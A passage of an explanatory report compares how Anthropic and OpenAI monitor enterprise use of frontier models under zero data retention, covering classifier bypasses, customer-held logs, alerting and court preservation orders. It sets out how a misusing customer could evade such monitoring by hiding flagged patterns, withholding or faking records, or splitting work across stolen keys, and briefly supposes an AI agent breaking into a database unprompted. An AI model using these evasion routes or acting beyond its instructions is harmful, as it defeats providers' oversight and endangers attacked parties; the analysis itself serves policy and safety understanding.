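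The margin also limits the damage when a bypass works. Many bypasses unlock only one narrow behaviour, so if the provider blocks a wide band of nearly harmless requests, a weak bypass may reach only that band. Anthropic classifies all the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor bypasses of this kind. That is plausible for the Amazon case, because many weaker models could do the same work, but Anthropic itself decides where the margin ends and real harm begins.

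Passing blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm from false positives, but it may also give users the help that the new classifier blocked, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards prevent it. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. The repair therefore did little to keep this knowledge from anyone. Its main benefit was to block a method that might have given users access to Fable 5's greater abilities, and perhaps to satisfy the government.

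### Monitoring records that the customer keeps

The dispute over stored conversations continued after Fable 5 returned. On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it presented as a way to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models. OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that looking at single requests was not enough.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and promised businesses new safeguards that would protect privacy as effectively as zero data retention does (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic described the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. More than 100 customers helped design it, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system.

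Somebody still stores the conversations in both systems. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, observed that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). "Zero data retention" now means the provider holds no readable copy, but the customer may have to keep one. The Stack noted that EFS requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

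| | Anthropic's rule of June | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that sells the model | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI in encrypted form | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who or what reads them | Software, and approved staff if necessary | Software | Software |
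| Who receives an alert | The provider | The customer in full; OpenAI only its category and severity | The customer in detail; Anthropic without the conversations |
| Who can act on it | The provider | The customer and OpenAI | Mainly the customer |

Suppose a bank uses Fable 5 under EFS, and an employee's account starts probing another company's network. The bank stores the prompts and replies in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Monitoring software checks this traffic over a period of time for signs of cyberattacks, biological weapons work or stolen login details. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the software runs occasional 15-minute scans. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the software, and the data never leave that company's environment.

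If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The bank's security staff can retrieve the case and look up the conversations in their own records, since it contains no prompts or replies. They then decide how to respond. According to Metz, Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the related data. Customers can choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review.

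Under PSP, the bank could keep the conversations itself or leave them on OpenAI's servers in a form that only the bank's keys can unlock. OpenAI's software examines related requests together. If it finds a risk, it sends OpenAI the type of activity and its severity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to restrict the account. The bank receives the full alert, can appeal, and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant conversations.

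Under both systems, the provider's staff no longer read the businesses' records, which addresses the businesses' main objection. But the businesses have more work, because somebody has to investigate the alerts. A large bank already employs people who can do this, but a small software company may not. Gogia said Anthropic had wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic largely moved to OpenAI's position.

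The providers give up useful evidence in return. Anthropic's investigators linked the GTG-1002 hackers to China partly through the logs, and they recognised the Russian buyer's scheme because they could read the briefings for his director. They would have learned much less from an alert labelled only "cyber, high severity". Most large, regulated businesses are unlikely to be fronts for spies, so the loss may be small if these systems remain limited to such customers.

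### When the customer is the one misusing the model

Alerts under EFS work best when the customer is a victim of the misuse and so wants to stop it. For example, hackers used one stolen API key for about three weeks, and an alert could have led its owner to replace it much sooner. A company would also want to know if an employee misused its account, or if an AI agent broke into a database without anyone's instructions.

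A company that deliberately misuses the model has the opposite interest. It receives the alert about its own activity, holds the only readable records and can refuse to share them. It also learns which requests the software noticed and can disguise later ones better. The provider has to decide how to respond using only a category and a severity level.

Suppose 10,000 businesses use such a system, and 10 of them are fronts for attackers. The software flags 9 of the 10, along with 1 per cent of the honest businesses, or about 100. Only 9 of the 109 flagged businesses, about 8 per cent, are then fronts for attackers. If the provider could read the conversations, its reviewers could probably clear most of the honest customers. If it can't read them, it can ban all 109 businesses or ask each for an explanation.

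Asking businesses for their records helps, since honest ones have more reason to show them. If 80 of the 100 honest businesses show their records and no attacker does, 29 businesses remain, and 9 of them, or 31 per cent, are attackers. That share is still too low to justify banning every business that refused. A law firm might refuse because its clients' documents are confidential, which is why it wanted the system. An attacker might also invent records or show only harmless ones.

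OpenAI has reserved stronger powers for this situation. By late November, its documentation allowed it to withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer for specific models. Under one arrangement, Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the conversations in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and staff do not read them unless the law requires it. Under another, Safety Retention, it can keep content its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent activity with severe risks.

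But OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. The notice gives an honest business time to object or move its sensitive work elsewhere, but it also warns an attacker, who can stop before OpenAI records anything useful. Safety Retention is therefore better at ending misuse under the customer's account than at finding out what has already happened.

Anthropic's published terms are less specific. According to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications while they wait for EFS, and it may change or withdraw this arrangement in response to misuse. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, so these customers can't simply ask for forbidden help. Anthropic's September announcement of EFS doesn't explain how the software would detect that a customer had removed records before a scan.

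Separate storage may also make it harder to detect one attacker who uses several customers' accounts. The hacker who stole 140,000 records switched between stolen keys for a month. If the monitoring software analyzes each customer's records separately, it can detect only part of such an operation at a time. The provider could compare alerts from different customers, but only if some of those parts look suspicious enough to trigger alerts.

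Both companies therefore depend heavily on choosing the right customers. OpenAI approves customers before they can use zero data retention, and Anthropic offers it for Fable models only to those it considers eligible. But some products built on Claude may extend the option to their own business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. That puts another company between Anthropic and the person who writes the request, a gap similar to the one the biology platform had used.

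### How far the two systems have spread

Neither system was ready when its maker announced it. OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not examine the technical details. The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. By late November OpenAI had a white paper, and its documentation offered the version in which customers provide the storage and must meet further technical requirements. PSP does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

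Anthropic began releasing an early version of EFS to eligible organisations on 23 November. Two days later, Help Net Security described it as a public beta available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with support for Microsoft's Foundry still to come. The standard 30-day rule still applied to other business customers using the Fable and Mythos models, including the new Fable 5.2.

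From September until EFS became available, some of the customers who had objected most could use Fable models with no stored text, although Anthropic had called such storage essential in August. Anthropic may have judged that these customers posed little risk, and it could still check each request as it arrived. But the exception came less than two weeks after OpenAI's offer, and Anthropic had warned that it would lose business if competitors did not adopt the same rule, so commercial pressure probably explains at least part of the decision. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* adds that customers had complained even though Anthropic had already declined to apply a similar rule to its latest Opus model.

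OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which would hide requests and replies from the company, even while its model processes them, by running the computation in an isolated hardware environment that restricts access to the data. In late November, the test included only a small group of companies, and OpenAI had set no date for a wider release. If it works as intended, OpenAI's staff could not read a customer's text at any point, and the company would have to control misuse using only software and whatever the customer chose to share.

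### What a court can demand

Stored conversations can also become evidence in a lawsuit, whatever the provider kept them for. OpenAI makes an exception to its usual 30-day deletion periods when the law requires it to keep data. That exception applied in 2025, when the court in *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted. The newspaper later demanded chat logs.

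A court order to preserve chats stops the provider from deleting them but doesn't give them to anyone. If the court grants a demand for logs, the other side's lawyers can read what users wrote. Both can affect users who have done nothing wrong and don't know about the case.

A preservation order also overrides a short storage period. If a provider normally deletes conversations after 30 days and a court suspends deletion for 180 days, the provider can end up holding as much as 210 days of conversations. A customer who accepted the original rule for Fable 5 had to consider this possibility, because Anthropic also makes an exception for data the law requires it to keep. Under zero data retention, the provider has almost no text for a court to preserve.

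Stored conversations can also serve the public. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases refused to keep most of the shooter's conversations secret. If they had been deleted, the victims' families could not check OpenAI's account of its monitoring against them. Storing chats for less time helps protect users from strangers reading them, but it also leaves less evidence of the provider's mistakes.

Customer-held storage changes who must produce conversations in a lawsuit. If a bank keeps its Fable 5 conversations in its own cloud account, someone suing Anthropic can't get a readable copy from Anthropic and would have to seek one from the bank, which could object on its own behalf. But someone suing the bank may now find 30 days of prompts and replies that would not have existed under the old zero-retention agreement.
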